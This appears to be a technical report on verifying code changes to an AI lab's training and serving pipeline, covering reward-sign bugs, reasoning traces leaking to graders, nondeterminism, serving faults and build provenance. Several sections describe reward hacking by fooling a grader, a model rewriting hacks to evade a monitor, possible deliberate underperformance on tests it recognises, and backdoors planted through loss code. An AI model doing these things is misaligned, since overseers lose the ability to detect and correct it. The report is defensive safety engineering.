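The plus sign in the reward line wouldn't appear in this table, because the edited program opens the same files, starts the same processes and makes no network connections. Only its output changes, so a comparison has to include the numbers the code computes as well as its interactions with the operating system.

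### How well detectors find malicious packages

The best measurements of this kind of detection come from people looking for malware in public package stores. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the public store for JavaScript. Three of the tools show the tradeoff:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
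|---|---|---|---|
| Packj in tracing mode | Runs the package and records what it does | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| GuardDog | Follows the flow of data through the code without running it | 89.9% | About 2.5% |
| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar examples of known malware to compare | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Packj caught the most malware of the three, but it also flagged 4,656 harmless packages. Harmless programs also start other programs and contact servers, so those actions alone don't reveal a program's purpose. Combinations of actions are more informative. On average, the tools detected 40.0% of packages that only collected data about the machine, 72.2% of those that only sent data out, and 85.4% of those that did both. This is a good reason to record file access and network requests together.

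False alarms matter so much because malware is rare. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, or about 2,500 a day. On average, the detector found 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day, few enough for one person to check. At Packj's false alarm rate, it would have raised nearly 1,600 a day. That figure is probably too high, since Guo and colleagues used popular packages, which tend to set off more false alarms. But *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) puts the usual rate for PyPI detectors at 15–30%, which would still mean hundreds a day.

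A laboratory that compares each change with the current code should get fewer false alarms than Packj did. It would flag a package that starts contacting a server, but not one that has always done so. These studies don't measure how much that helps.

They are also weak evidence about a skilled saboteur. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 80.3% of the malicious packages contained nothing designed to avoid detection. The tools did much worse on packages that first checked what kind of machine they were running on, catching an average of 51.7% according to the paper's introduction and 39.5% according to its results section. Someone attacking a particular laboratory would have good reason to add such a check.

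### Code that stays dormant during tests

A clean run tests the code only under the conditions of that run. Code that behaves well in the sandbox may behave badly on a later date, on a larger cluster or with production settings. The XZ backdoor, for example, worked only on some Linux systems.

This can happen by accident. Suppose the laboratory's training program counts the tokens (pieces of text) it has processed and stores the total as a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A test on one million tokens passes. In the real job, each step processes four million tokens, so the counter overflows at step 537 and typically jumps to a large negative number. If the program uses that counter to set how strongly it penalises harmful answers, training goes wrong from then on.

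Repeating the same test doesn't help much. A fault that occurs at random in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But the overflow won't appear in any of them, because none processes enough tokens to trigger it.

The laboratory can make the test more like production by using the same container and settings, moving the clock forward, starting counters near their limits and making the code detect thousands of machines. Starting the token counter at 2.147 billion would expose the overflow within seconds. But the laboratory can't test every combination of conditions, since just twenty on/off settings give more than a million, and a saboteur may know which ones the tests use.

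Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find instructions that the tests never reached. Broad rules produce many false warnings on ordinary software. With such rules, Packj caught 98.7% of the malicious npm packages but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones. Strict rules are much more practical in a small folder of reward code. A reward should depend on the chatbot's answer, so this code has almost no legitimate reason to read the date, the machine's name or the number of GPUs. A coverage tool can also list every changed line that no test executed, so the author can add a test or explain why the line is there. The coverage tool won't catch a line that runs in every test but misbehaves only with certain numbers, as the token counter does.

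The laboratory should therefore keep monitoring the code after the merge. It can compare the real training job's actions with the sandbox record, and stop the job if it contacts a new server or a counter suddenly goes negative. The code may already have affected the weights by then, so fast detection matters. If the monitor stops the job at step 537 and the last checkpoint is from step 500, the laboratory loses 37 steps of training, but it loses a month of training if nobody notices for that long.

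## Testing how a change affects the model's behaviour

If a tired colleague approves the plus sign in the reward line, the change passes every check described so far. Its hash and signature are valid, and it opens no unexpected files in the sandbox. The harm comes from the rewards the line computes and what a model learns from them, so the laboratory has to test those as well.

Such tests take anywhere from a second on an ordinary processor to days on a cluster. It makes sense to run the cheap ones on every proposal and the expensive ones only on changes that pass. For the invented laboratory, the order might look like this:

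| Test | Rough time | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of rules that must hold | Seconds | A reversed sign, or private reasoning that reaches the grader | A penalty cut from 0.5 to 0.45 |
| Comparison of outputs before and after | Minutes | Any difference on the sample inputs | Differences on other inputs |
| Short training runs on a small model | Hours | A reward that quickly teaches bad behaviour | Effects that need a larger model or a longer run |
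| Behavioural evaluations of a checkpoint or server | Hours to days | Changes in what users would see | Rare triggers, and bad behaviour that a model avoids when it recognises a test |

### Rules that must hold

A unit test runs a small piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the result. The most useful ones for reward code check a rule that should survive any sensible edit, such as "of two equally good answers, the more harmful one earns less":

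```
def test_harm_lowers_reward():
    assert reward(quality=0.7, harm=0.9) < reward(quality=0.7, harm=0.0)
```

With the minus sign, the test compares 0.25 with 0.7 and passes. With the plus sign, it compares 1.15 with 0.7 and fails.

Because this test uses made-up numbers, it would still pass if a colleague redefined `harm` elsewhere as a safety score, where higher is better. The laboratory therefore needs a second test that runs a polite refusal and a harmful answer through the real scoring programs and checks that the refusal gets the higher reward.

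### The reversed sign in GPT-2's training

In 2019, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and training pushed GPT-2 towards text with a high predicted score. Training on that score alone can produce gibberish that happens to score well. One sample in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reads "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The developers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

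`total = score - β * drift`

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and drift is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original's.

Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. The paper doesn't give the arithmetic, but the simplest reading is that the first flip negated the whole total and the second restored the penalty, leaving `-score - β * drift`. Training then favoured fluent text with the lowest possible score. Without the second flip, the total would have been `-score + β * drift`, which rewards drift and would normally produce incoherent text.

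In the paper's formula for the ideal result of correct training, the probability of a text is proportional to its probability under the original model times e^(score/β). If two continuations were equally likely at first and have scores of 1 and −1, correct training with β = 1 makes the first e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. Reversing the sign of the score makes the second about 7.4 times as likely as the first. Gibberish stays rare either way, because the original model gave it almost no probability.

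The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The developers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests giving every labeller a way to stop training, like the Andon cord that lets a Toyota worker halt the production line. That would have shortened the run, but a unit test could have prevented the problem by passing one cheerful and one explicit continuation through the reorganised code and checking that the cheerful one received a higher reward.

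### Reasoning traces that reached the grader

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, for signs of cheating. If the reward code also processes the traces and gives low scores to those that mention cheating, training may teach the model to keep cheating without mentioning it. Developers who rely on the traces therefore try to keep them out of the reward code's input.

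Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that this separation failed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, technology and maths problems. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were trained with the same fault.

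Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made. A grader that checks only the final answer would have ignored the reasoning, but in some cases the graders included preference models, which judge a response as a whole. Mythos Preview was also slightly better than earlier models at completing a secret side task without revealing it. On one test, it succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning traces, compared with roughly zero for previous models. The error may have contributed to this increase, but the model's greater general ability may have too.

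Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that a separate error had already exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6. It suggests having someone read 100 random inputs exactly as the reward code receives them. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is 99.98% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰), but if only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%.

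A unit test can check every task's code instead of a sample of episodes. It places a random marker in the reasoning of a practice episode and fails if the marker appears in anything the grader receives. This would very probably have caught the 8% error, provided it ran on every type of task. It would miss a leak if the program summarised the reasoning and lost the marker before sending the summary to the grader. Redwood Research's other proposal covers that case by changing the reasoning, leaving the rest of the episode alone, and checking whether the reward changes.

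Redwood Research guesses that somebody could have noticed the error in a few hours, and that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. These are an outsider's estimates, but even several times as much work would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos Preview did not depend much on the reasoning traces. A laboratory that depends on them more would lose more from the same mistake.

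### Comparing outputs before and after

Some changes, such as reorganising code, as OpenAI's developers did in 2019, aren't supposed to affect results. Developers can test such a change by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 sample answers and checking that the rewards are identical. This would have exposed the GPT-2 bug, which reversed the scores throughout, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about explicit text. It would also catch a reduction in the penalty from 0.5 to 0.45, because the reward for the harmful answer in the earlier example would rise from 0.25 to 0.295.

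If a change is meant to alter the reward, the comparison is more useful to the reviewer than a diff. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so the build system can list the pairs of answers whose ranking has reversed. For the plus sign, that list would include a refusal that used to score higher than a harmful answer and now scores lower.

The comparison can also cover the text that a model receives. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, two months after the unreviewed edit to Grok's system prompt, xAI updated code upstream of its chatbot's account on X. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally restored old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

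xAI then ran experiments to find the lines responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Together, by xAI's account, they led Grok to echo hate speech that was already in a thread.

A build system could have assembled the full text Grok would receive for ten sample posts under both the old code and the new, and shown the difference. The old instructions would have appeared as added lines within seconds, without anyone running the model. A reviewer might still have approved them, since an instruction to match a post's tone sounds harmless. So xAI also needed to run the new version on threads containing extremist posts and read the replies.

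### Why the same code gives different answers

Comparing a model's answers is harder, because the same code can produce different answers to the same question. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but developers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

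The cause was rounding combined with batching. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and the software picks the fastest way to do the sums for a batch of that size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, describe how a graphics processor may split one request's sum between two of its cores when it has little else to do, and give the whole sum to one core when it is busy. Suppose the machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

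| Load | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Busy: one core adds from left to right | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does each later step | 100 |
| Quiet: two cores each add a pair | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101 | 101 |

Real machines keep more digits, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. A user can therefore get a different answer because other people were using the server.

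Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, have another source of variation. *DiFR* (2025) explains that those parts have limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on what else is in the batch. Higher numerical precision makes differences smaller and rarer, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it does not guarantee they will disappear.

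Training can vary even with identical inputs, because parallel cores may add their results in whatever order they finish.

### What deterministic execution costs

Engineers can remove this variation by forcing a fixed order of addition. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a popular model server, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

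The penalty can be much larger on bigger models. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%. Their system avoids much of this loss by padding every batch to the same size during token generation, so the fast software always adds numbers in the same order. In one comparison, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the usual deterministic method and 32.6 with theirs.

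For training, *DASH* (2026) reported that determinism can reduce the speed of one important step, the backward pass of attention, by up to 37.9%. A newer method may avoid this slowdown. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) rounds each contribution to a whole number on a common scale before adding it. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, so no core has to wait for another. On one type of processor, this was 1.05 times as fast as the best nondeterministic version. The rest of a training job, including the exchange of data between machines, must still be made deterministic.

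If a laboratory tests changes in deterministic mode before a merge, it can require an edit that shouldn't affect the model's answers to reproduce every token exactly. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that cost is why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Pre-merge testing is a form of verification, and running 1,000 test prompts at a third of the normal speed costs little.

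Zhao and colleagues promise identical answers only if the hardware, the software and the way the model is split among processors stay the same. A legitimate speed improvement often changes the order in which numbers are added, so it fails an exact comparison. The laboratory then has to decide how much difference to accept.

### How a tolerance can hide a fault

Tests usually allow a tolerance, passing if the old and new numbers differ by less than some limit. When a test fails, the quickest way to make it pass is to raise the limit. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of treating small numerical differences as harmless.

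Suppose the invented laboratory uses a grading model whose scores vary a little, and someone has raised the tolerance on rewards to 0.1. Cutting the harm penalty from 0.5 to 0.45 changes a reward by at most 0.05, so the test passes on every possible answer. Checking the average difference in reward would reveal the change. Random variation raises rewards as often as it lowers them, so if it is typically about 0.03, the average difference over 1,000 answers should stay within roughly 0.002 of zero. The weaker penalty can only raise rewards, and if the answers have an average harm of 0.3, it raises them by 0.015 on average, far outside that range.

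The average difference can be small even when a few numbers are completely wrong, if nearly all the others are right, so the test should limit both the average difference and the largest one.

Small differences can also build up during reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another updates the weights. The two often compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through a run with no correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for it or made the two programs compute identical probabilities.

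### Anthropic's serving bugs, 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. The weights were fine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong, and a targeted test could have exposed each fault:

| Fault | What users got | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers, for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour | Send labelled requests after each routing change and check which servers answer |
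| From 25 August, a wrong setting corrupted the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Count characters that don't belong to the language of the prompt |
| From late August, a compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token | Odd word choices that came and went | Compare the tokens with a slower, exact calculation at many batch sizes |

The routing fault shows how a harmless-looking change can make an existing bug worse. It affected few people until 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine adjustment to how it spread requests among servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others.

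The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Parts of the program used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem itself and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could also make the bug appear or disappear.

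A test in deterministic mode might well have missed this fault, because forcing a fixed order of addition requires different software from that used to serve users. The laboratory needs deterministic runs to isolate the effect of an edit, and separate runs with production settings and realistic batch sizes to find similar faults.

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to small groups of users. It admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and says that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which leaves the final score unchanged. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and has promised to run them continuously on the production system.

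### Short training runs

For changes to training code, the next step is to train a small model for a few hours and see what it learns. The average reward is a poor guide because it rises even when the sign is reversed. The laboratory needs a measure of harm that doesn't use the edited code, and somebody should read a few dozen answers. If the sign is reversed, the trend should be obvious well before the run ends, since OpenAI's model learned its bad behaviour quickly.

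Subtler changes are hard to separate from ordinary variation between runs. The GPT-2 paper reports a gain of three points on a summarisation score from one way of collecting data, but a footnote says that the gap might be largely noise and that repeating the runs was expensive. If scores typically vary by one point between runs, detecting a drop of one point takes about 16 runs of each version, at the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a drop of half a point takes about 63 runs of each.

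Deterministic training guarantees that two runs of the old code end with identical weights, so any difference after an edit must come from the edit. But even an edit that only changes how a number is rounded can make training proceed slightly differently, and comparing one run of each version can't show whether the new code generally produces worse models.

A small model may also be unable to misbehave in the ways a larger one can. Anthropic found one case of reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task as intended, in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. A small model might never be persuasive enough to do that, so the flaw in the grader would go unnoticed until a larger model exploited it. Anthropic ran its own experiments on how misalignment arises with Claude Sonnet 4 models, and says that Mythos Preview's much greater ability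 limits how far the results apply.

The laboratory can reduce the risk by training models of two or three sizes and checking whether a problem grows with size. It can also monitor the real run. Anthropic tested its monitor on a set of known reward hacks, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. But when Mythos Preview could repeatedly rewrite the hacks and see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of those tested below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

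### How many samples a comparison needs

Behavioural evaluations run a finished checkpoint or server on many prompts and count the bad outputs. If a change doubles the rate of bad outputs from 1% to 2%, a test with 100 prompts would give about one bad output for the old version and two for the new. A difference that small often arises by chance.

A standard formula gives the number of samples needed for each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

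n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that two equally good versions would trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 1% and 2%, n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300. Smaller differences and rarer faults need far more:

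| Old rate | New rate | Samples per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | About 163,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The formula assumes independent samples. A laboratory that runs 23 prompts 100 times each gets 2,300 outputs, but they cover only 23 situations. Testing both versions on the same varied prompts usually helps, because an unusually difficult prompt then affects both.

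Running many evaluations creates false alarms. If a harmless change goes through 20 independent tests at 5% significance, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Engineers who see false alarms most weeks will learn to ignore the results. It is better to repeat any failed test with fresh prompts and block the change only if the test fails again.

### Rare triggers and backdoors

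Suppose the laboratory runs 10,000 prompts and finds no bad outputs. If the true rate of bad outputs were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. So the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day could still produce up to about 3,000 bad outputs. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

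If one input in a million triggers the fault, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests. Ten million daily requests would contain about ten such inputs. A saboteur can choose a far rarer trigger, such as a phrase that nobody would write by accident.

An attacker can give a model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, by changing only the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) demonstrated this, mostly with image classifiers. The attack modified the code that computes the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, so that the model learned a second task alongside its real one. The attacker didn't have to touch the stored training data or see the finished model. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed high, so an ordinary evaluation would not have detected the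 backdoor.

The researchers also proposed a defence. Teaching the second task required extra passes through the model, so a defender could record which calculations a trusted version of the loss code performs and check whether the changed version adds any. This before-and-after comparison takes much less computation than searching for an unknown trigger, but it works less well when a proposed change adds calculations for a legitimate reason.

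Later defences examine the internal activity of the finished model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple classifier could use this activity to predict almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had inserted the backdoors themselves, and the method may not work on a backdoor that an attacker has designed to evade it. Loss code is usually short, so reviewing it carefully before the merge is still better protection than trying to find a backdoor afterwards.

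### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well in an evaluation because it has recognised the evaluation. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably recognise the company's tests of secret-keeping, and says it therefore can't rule out that the model did worse on them on purpose. Anthropic also reports that it found the most worrying behaviour in early versions when its staff used the model for complex work, not through its evaluation suite.

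Comparing two versions' test scores may not reveal that a code change has made the model worse in real use, because both versions may recognise the test and behave well during it. The change may also make the test easier to recognise. Redwood Research warns that training on examples that resemble a test, or that come from the same process as the test, might teach a model to spot it.

An edit to a data filter could cause this by accident if it let copies of the tests into the training data. Anthropic guards against such leaks by looking for canary strings, unusual pieces of text that the creators of a test include so that developers can find the test and exclude it. The laboratory can add another unit test that runs a document containing a canary string through the edited filter and fails the proposal if the filter doesn't remove the document.

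Realistic prompts make it harder for the model to recognise a test. The laboratory can take prompts from its employees' everyday work with the model, remove private details, and replay them on the old and new versions. For an agent, the laboratory also has to reproduce the files and tools the agent had at the time, since an empty folder or a fake email account may reveal the test.

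## Confirming that the code that runs is the code that was approved

A training cluster doesn't run the commit that Alice and Bob approved. It runs a container that a build system made from that commit, and the two can differ. Suppose the invented laboratory merges the correct reward line, with its minus sign, as commit `61ad`. The plus sign can still reach the training job by several routes:

| Where | How the plus sign gets in | Similar real case |
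|---|---|---|
| Build machine | A hidden program edits the reward file during each build | SolarWinds, 2020 |
| Build cache | The build loads a saved file that another job has poisoned | Ultralytics, 2024 |
| Package store | Someone with stolen credentials uploads a package that the build system never made | LiteLLM, 2026 |
| Download store | Someone with leaked credentials replaces the finished file | Codecov, 2021 |
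| Training cluster | Someone logs in and edits the file where the job runs | The sabotage that ByteDance alleges, 2024 |

SLSA recommends that every finished file come with a signed statement of its origin. It advises against relying on permissions alone to block all these routes, for instance by letting only the build system write to the container store, because permissions are almost impossible to get right in practice.

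### A build attestation, field by field

That statement is a build attestation. In the format that SLSA defines, simplified and with invented hashes, the one for the laboratory's training container might look like this:

```
subject:               training container, sha256 7b1f
buildType:             container from a repository
externalParameters:    repository lab/training, branch main
resolvedDependencies:  lab/training, commit 61ad
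                       base container, sha256 c90e
builder:               lab-builder
startedOn:             1 December 2026, 09:14 UTC
```

The `subject` is the hash of the finished container, so nobody can claim that the statement describes a different container. The `buildType` identifies the build procedure, which a checking program needs to know to interpret the other fields.

The `externalParameters` are the values chosen by whoever requested the build. An attacker may be able to request one, so SLSA treats these values as untrusted and requires a check on them. The `resolvedDependencies` record what those values resolved to. The branch `main` can point to a different commit tomorrow, but the record shows that this build used `61ad`. Docker's attestations also record the hash of a base container that the build file names only by a tag. If the team later learns that attackers moved the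 tag, it can search its attestations for the bad hash and find every affected container.

The `builder` is the build platform, which SLSA defines to include its hardware and the people who run it. The platform signs the whole statement, and anyone who accepts the signature is trusting the platform, its hardware and those people.

The list of dependencies is the weakest part. Even at its highest build level, SLSA requires only a best effort to make this list complete, and it doesn't require a direct record of what a build exchanges with its caches.

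### An admission gate at work

As SLSA's *Build* points out, provenance does nothing unless somebody inspects it. The laboratory can make the cluster's scheduler inspect it before starting any job. Its policy might be:

```
signed by:      lab-builder
subject:        same hash as the container about to start
repository:     lab/training
branch:         main
approvals:      two people, for this exact commit
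other options:  none
```

A build attestation has no standard field for approvals, so the gate reads them from a separate signed record, such as one kept by gittuf. Suppose two jobs arrive, one using the container described above and the other using a container Alice built from her own branch, where she had changed the sign.

| Check | Container from `main` | Container from Alice's branch |
|---|---|---|
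| Signature | lab-builder | lab-builder |
| Hash | Matches | Matches |
| Repository | `lab/training` | `lab/training` |
| Branch | `main` | `alice/new-reward` |
| Approvals | Alice and Bob | None |
| Other options | None | None |
| Decision | Start the job | Refuse |

Alice's container has a genuine signature because the real build system built it, so a gate that checked only signatures and hashes would have started her job. The last line of the policy matters because Alice could also add code to a build of `main` if the build system had an option to install an extra package. SLSA therefore recommends rejecting any option the policy doesn't recognise.

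An attacker who can edit the policy can add `alice/new-reward` to it. SLSA suggests two-party control over such edits, so the policy should be kept in the same protected repository as the reward code. The gate should also refuse containers that have no attestation. Teams may be tempted to let these through when they first adopt a gate, but an attacker could then bypass the gate by leaving the attestation out.

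The gate checks a container once, when the job starts. If Alice can log in to the cluster, she may be able to edit the reward file inside the running container. The laboratory can prevent most such edits by making the container's files read-only and giving few people access to the machines. Jobs also shouldn't load Python files from a shared folder, as is common in research, because the container's hash doesn't cover those files.

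The gate also can't detect a mistaken approval. SLSA states that its levels don't measure code quality or protect against an organisation that deliberately produces malicious software.

### The SLSA build levels

How much an attestation is worth depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero, where level 0 requires nothing:

| Level | What the build system must do | What that adds | Who could still slip in the plus sign |
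|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce a record of each build, which may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building a commit that nobody merged | Anyone who can change the container and its record |
| 2 | Run on a hosted platform that signs the record | Exposes changes made after the build | Anyone who can interfere with the build, and the platform's operators |
| 3 | Stop builds from influencing one another, and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Makes tampering during a build much harder | The platform's operators, or someone who takes over the platform |

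The attacker uploaded the LiteLLM packages directly, so SLSA level 2 would have exposed them if installers had required an attestation from the project's build system. The SolarWinds attackers compromised the build platform itself, which even level 3 doesn't cover, according to the SLSA specification.

The gate keeps a list of the builders it recognises and the highest level at which it trusts each one, because a builder's own claim to a level isn't enough. In SLSA's example, a builder claims level 3 but the gate trusts it only to level 2.

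### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. In December 2024, attackers released four versions of it that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

The first two malicious Ultralytics releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, came out of the project's real release process. The attackers used a pull request to run code in one of the project's GitHub jobs, and that code poisoned a cache that the release build later loaded. The malicious code was never in the repository. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 appeared on 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for one hour.

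These packages had valid attestations that correctly named the repository and workflow that produced them. But the attestations didn't show that the build had also used a poisoned cache.

On 7 December the attackers published two more versions, this time using an old, unrevoked PyPI access token that was still available to the project's build jobs. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests the token may have been left over from before the project switched to short-lived credentials.

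| Versions | Route | Attestation | What a gate like the laboratory's would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The real release build, with a poisoned cache | Valid | Accept |
| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | A direct upload with an old token | None | Refuse |

PyPI's provenance signing worked as designed during the Ultralytics attack, and it helped the investigation. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, says Ultralytics had no basis for claiming that the attack had bypassed the signing. PyPI's staff could tell from the attestations that the first bad versions had come through the project's workflow, so the malicious code had to be either in the repository or added during the build. But it was users who raised the alarm. According to Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, they noticed that the package didn't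 match the code on GitHub, and one reported that a processor was running at 100%.

Attackers exploited the same weakness 17 months later in the attack on TanStack's JavaScript packages. The release job loaded a poisoned cache, and the attackers' code then searched the job's memory for the short-lived token that identified the job to other services. The attackers used that token to publish malicious packages directly to npm. SLSA (2026) reports that all of these packages had attestations pointing to the correct repository, workflow and branch.

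Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, describes those attestations as valid at SLSA's build level 3, but the attack seems inconsistent with that level's requirements. Level 3 requires that builds can't influence one another and that build steps can't reach the secrets used for signing. In this attack, one job poisoned another's cache, and the attackers' code got hold of a token that let it obtain a valid attestation. A laboratory should check for itself how well its build platform isolates jobs. It should also build releases without a shared cache, as PyPI recommends. Release builds will take longer, but a laboratory makes far fewer of them than test builds.

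### Signed steps and independent rebuilds

A build attestation covers one step. A framework called in-toto covers the whole sequence. The project's owner signs a list of the steps, who may perform each one, and how the output of one feeds into the next. Whoever performs a step then signs the hashes of what went in and what came out. For the laboratory's container, the records might be:

| Step | Signed by | Input | Output |
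|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Alice and Bob | The proposed change | Code `61ad` |
| Test | Test machine | Code `61ad` | Code `61ad`, unchanged |
| Build | lab-builder | Code `61ad` | Container `7b1f` |
| Scan | Scanning machine | Container `7b1f` | Container `7b1f`, unchanged |

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, explain that this lets a user check that only the expected parties carried out each step, and in the expected order. If someone swaps the code between the test and the build, the build's input no longer matches the test's output. If someone skips the test, its record is missing. But users still have to trust the owner who signed the list, and they have to trust each signer to report honestly, since a compromised build machine like the one at SolarWinds would sign the record of its malicious output.

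Reproducible builds remove much of the need for that trust. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The laboratory can then build the container on two separately managed systems and compare the hashes. An attacker has to compromise both systems in the same way to avoid detection.

Rebuilding the code on a second system and comparing the hashes would have caught the poisoned Ultralytics packages, provided the second build didn't load the same cache. It would not catch malicious code in the source itself, or in a compiler that both systems use. Making a build reproducible also takes work, because many build tools write the current time into their output or store files in whatever order the disk returns them, and either is enough to change the hash. For a container full of compiled GPU software, the laboratory may have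 to settle for making its own code reproducible and pinning the rest.

### Signing a model's files

A model server loads weights as well as code, and someone could replace either. In the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format, the publisher hashes every file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again, compare the results with the list and check the signature. The list includes settings files as well as weights, so these checks also detect changes to the template that turns a conversation into the model's input.

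Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe a working version built on Sigstore. To save time, it splits large files into pieces of one gigabyte, hashes the pieces in parallel, and then hashes the list of results. They timed it on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
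|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
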